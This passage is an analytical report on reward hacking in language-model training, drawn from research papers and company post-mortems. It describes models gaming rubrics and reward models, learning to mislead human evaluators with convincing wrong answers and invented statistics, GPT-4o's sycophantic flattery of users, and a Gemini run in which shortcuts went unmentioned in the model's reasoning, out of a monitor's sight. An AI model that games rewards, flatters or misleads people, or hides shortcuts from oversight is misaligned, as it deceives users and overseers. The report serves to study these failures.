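The rubrics give about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the first kind of criterion to 43%, while its score on the second kind fell slightly. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more claims and therefore more false ones, although meeting more criteria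 was not associated with a higher share of false claims.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. This fits their explanation, but they note that their analysis is correlational, and they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

The rubric-free verdict also depends on the judges' instructions, which told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from what the judges were asked to value. Still, a drop in factual correctness makes answers worse by almost any standard.

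### Later runs and a partial remedy

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a steeper decline in similar experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, grade the policy on other benchmarks every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, its score from Sonnet fell 22 points from its peak.

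Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge can't explain this, because it would move the whole curve up or down by the same amount. That is true only of a bias that affects all responses equally. In the running example, the judge always overrates bad responses by 2 points, yet its average error grows from 0.06 to 1.26 as bad responses become common. A stronger judge that scored bulleted summaries too low would give falling scores to a policy that used more of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out errors that change with the policy. They add other evidence, including that the policy's answers became uniform and template-like late in training.

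Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a question, so that no single criterion earns reward every time. On science questions, this raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. But the policy trained without this remedy had peaked at 67.5, so stopping early would have helped more if the developer had a stronger judge to show when to stop. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary approach that repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins.

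### A reward model that favored apologies

Some exploits are easy for a person to spot. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologizing, until training collapsed. This is a single illustrated case, so we can't infer from it how common such failures are.

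The proposed remedy updates the reward model at every training step and gives it access to the policy's internal activations, which differ noticeably between exploitative and normal responses. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.5% to 35.6%.

However, the updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, the method treats the highest-scoring response as better and the lowest-scoring response as worse. A reward model that already scores apologies highest would therefore label them as good examples. The activations might help it tell the two kinds of response apart, but they don't contain the information that apologies are bad.

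### Wrong answers that convince people

People can catch a policy that apologizes constantly, but they may miss subtler errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

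The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they used a reward model trained on either public preferences from Chatbot Arena or careful evaluations of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval by evaluators | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
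|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the model did improve and misled people far less often, so the fault was in the reward, not the training method.

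The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The policy had learned to satisfy a proxy that resembled people's checks, and what it learned also helped its wrong answers pass the people's checks.

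The experiment used small models, and only ten people evaluated the programs. Even so, it means that a rise in human approval after training isn't reliable evidence of better answers when people have little time to check them.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel of judges has a similar weakness if its members share errors. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ̄, the panel's effective number of independent judges is

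$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 shared errors when judging pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.

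Adding more judges helps very little, because the effective number of judges can never exceed 1/ρ̄. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another, using 1,000 items each labeled by 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be wrong. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent when the judges share a prompt.

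The panel in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues used the same grading prompt as the training judge. If the panel shares an error with the training judge, it also credits the criterion, so the exploitation goes unnoticed and the measured exploitation rate is too low. If the panel's members share an error that the training judge doesn't make, they unanimously reject a criterion that the answer met, and the measured rate is too high. Adding more judges of the same kind can't distinguish these cases.

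### What expert labels add

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts on 100 questions in each field, with about 3,200 labels per field, each for whether an answer met one criterion. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies met and unmet criteria. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the stronger training judge about 80, and the cheap judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

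So the experts' labels support the ranking of the two training judges but give little reason to trust the panel over the stronger one. The panel may have been wrong to reject some of the 15% to 28% of new credits it rejected in those runs. The experts also labeled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policy. The two training judges differed by four to six points on those answers, which gave little indication of how differently they would behave under optimization.

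Blinding prevents bias from evaluators who expect the trained model to be better. Wen and colleagues didn't tell evaluators which model had written an answer and never showed anyone the same question twice. They used 250 questions per task and about 150 hours of people's time. The evaluators were still misled, so a blinded study also needs to give evaluators enough time or use an answer key that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer is.

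A blind expert comparison of the medical answers from before and after training would need few labels. If physicians preferred the answers from before training 78% of the time, as the rubric-free judges did, 30 comparisons would have about a 90% chance of showing a statistically significant preference. At half an hour each, the rate in the *ProMedical* project, they would take 15 hours.

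## Cases from deployed models

Developers of commercial models sometimes publicly explain how a fault got into a product or a training run. Their accounts are the best evidence outsiders have about training at full scale. But companies choose what to publish, and none of the accounts here comes with a control run that outsiders can examine. In some of these cases, nobody had identified the bias before training, so training included no correction for it.

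### User feedback in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their weights shape the result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

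Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 1 point below an honest one, and user feedback scores it 2 points above. The base policy agrees 10% of the time, and β is 4.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Reward for agreeing, relative to honesty | Agreeing answers after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
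| 80% | 20% | −0.4 | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | −0.1 | 7% |
| 60% | 40% | +0.2 | 20% |

Suppose each of two changes moves 10 points of weight to user feedback. Training with either change alone still makes sycophancy rarer, but training with both doubles its frequency because the average reward gap changes sign, which is the condition for an increase in the covariance account of sycophancy. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

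Three kinds of checks could have caught the problem before release. OpenAI's offline evaluations of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test comparing the new model with the old one, the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

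The A/B test missed the fault because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, those measures improve for the same reason that the training reward does. Poor coverage in the usual sense can't explain the miss, because the users in the test were rating the new model's own answers. The people who evaluated answers for Wen and colleagues made a similar mistake when they approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Only the expert testers judged the new model's answers by a different standard, and OpenAI gave their unease less weight than the quantitative results.

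A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the behavior on too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer within seconds, but the harm from bad encouragement may take weeks to appear. The company said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

As an immediate fix, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

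The case fits the mechanism fairly well. The new signal was an easily collected proxy with a bias toward agreement, and the tests that might have exposed the bias either didn't measure it or shared it. But OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it reported no training run that changed only the feedback signal. The rollback shows that the update caused the behavior, but not which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI also says that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

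### A playful personality and the word "goblin"

The sycophantic update caused trouble within days, while an odder habit, using metaphors about creatures, spread through several generations of OpenAI's models. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. OpenAI used a reward signal for that style to train the model to follow these instructions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the signal also happened to favor creature metaphors.

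The first clear sign of the problem came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. No evaluation score had collapsed and no training metric had spiked. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to have it included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

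The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task containing neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with those words.

This comparison of average rewards is the mean-gap check. OpenAI could in principle have made it before training, but only if it had thought to count goblins. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't indicate how large the reward advantage was. It also doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the surrounding style, since outputs with goblins may have been more playful in general, and that may have raised their rewards. Rewriting outputs to add or remove only the creature would test this.

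The habit also spread to prompts where OpenAI had never applied the reward. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This probably happened because all prompts share the same weights, since an exact tilt would have left the other prompts unchanged. Even a careful check of only the Nerdy personality would have missed a third of the goblin mentions.

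The habit also spread through reused data. OpenAI uses some model-written outputs as examples in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Many examples in the data for GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins, and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. One model's reward bias can thus become part of the next model's base policy. Any later reward with the same bias would then amplify the habit faster, because the habit would start out more common. A reward that neither favors nor penalizes goblins would leave the habit in place.

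OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that suppresses these mentions.

The case is evidence that a reward can spread a feature nobody intended to reward well beyond the prompts where the developer applied it. The audit, the concentration in one personality and the parallel rise elsewhere all point to the reward as the cause. A stronger test would be to train a new model from the start without the reward and with the filtered data, but OpenAI did not train GPT-5.5 that way. The case is much weaker evidence about why corrections fail, because the bias was unknown.

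### A penalty on written reasoning

Mentions of goblins are easy to count once somebody thinks to do it, but developers can see other faults mainly because the model writes about them. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

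Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features that indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

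If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Selection alone would produce this pattern if shortcuts earned reward and mentioning them lost some of it, so the model need not have learned to conceal anything. The ratio of unmentioned to mentioned shortcuts grew about 4.5-fold, as it would under an exact tilt if mentioning a shortcut lowered reward by 1.5/β points.

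A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Google could see that it wasn't because it also looked for shortcuts in the solutions. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar substitution with a length penalty, but the penalty here was accidental, so nobody had fitted or checked it as a correction.

As an approximate control, Google had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This makes the penalty the most likely cause of the decline, although outsiders have only Google's summary of the two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy keeps the reasoning useful as a warning, but it doesn't remove the reward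 for taking shortcuts.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake as Google, and did so more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, gave a misleading picture of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick because the votes were for a different version from the one people could download. Meta's release announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, cited a score of 1417 and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second and had an expressive, emoji-filled style that the downloadable model lacked, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable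 version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, added the public version to the ranking and tightened its rules. It didn't specify in the statement what reward Meta used, so we can't tell whether the model was trained on arena votes, a reward model or something else.

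The votes were real human preferences, but they labeled one policy's answers and people used them to judge another policy. The new rules address that mismatch, but not the possibility that voters favor a style, which would affect a model even if its developer released the exact version that competed.

The arena already had a correction for style. The ranking estimates a strength θ for each model, such that the log-odds of model A beating model B are θ_A − θ_B. With the adjustment, they become

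$$\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma\cdot(z_A-z_B),$$

where z lists the style features of each answer and γ is how much each feature sways voters. θ then estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. If formatting alone wins 57% of votes between otherwise equal models, it is worth about 50 points on the arena's scale, and the adjustment removes them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method for length and for markdown features such as headers, bold type and lists, and the ranking changed.

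Emojis and a cheerful tone weren't on that list, so a model could gain votes from them without any adjustment. When *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added controls for the number of emojis and a five-level measure of sentiment, the experimental Llama 4 model dropped in rank. Such a correction covers only the features its designers thought of, so the list has to grow as developers tune their models in new directions.

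This case is still the loosest fit of the four. LMArena applied its adjustment to a ranking, and there is no evidence that Meta trained against the adjusted score. The drop is also not a reliable measure of the bias. Chen and colleagues note that their analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may accompany better answers, in which case controlling for it would also remove some real quality.
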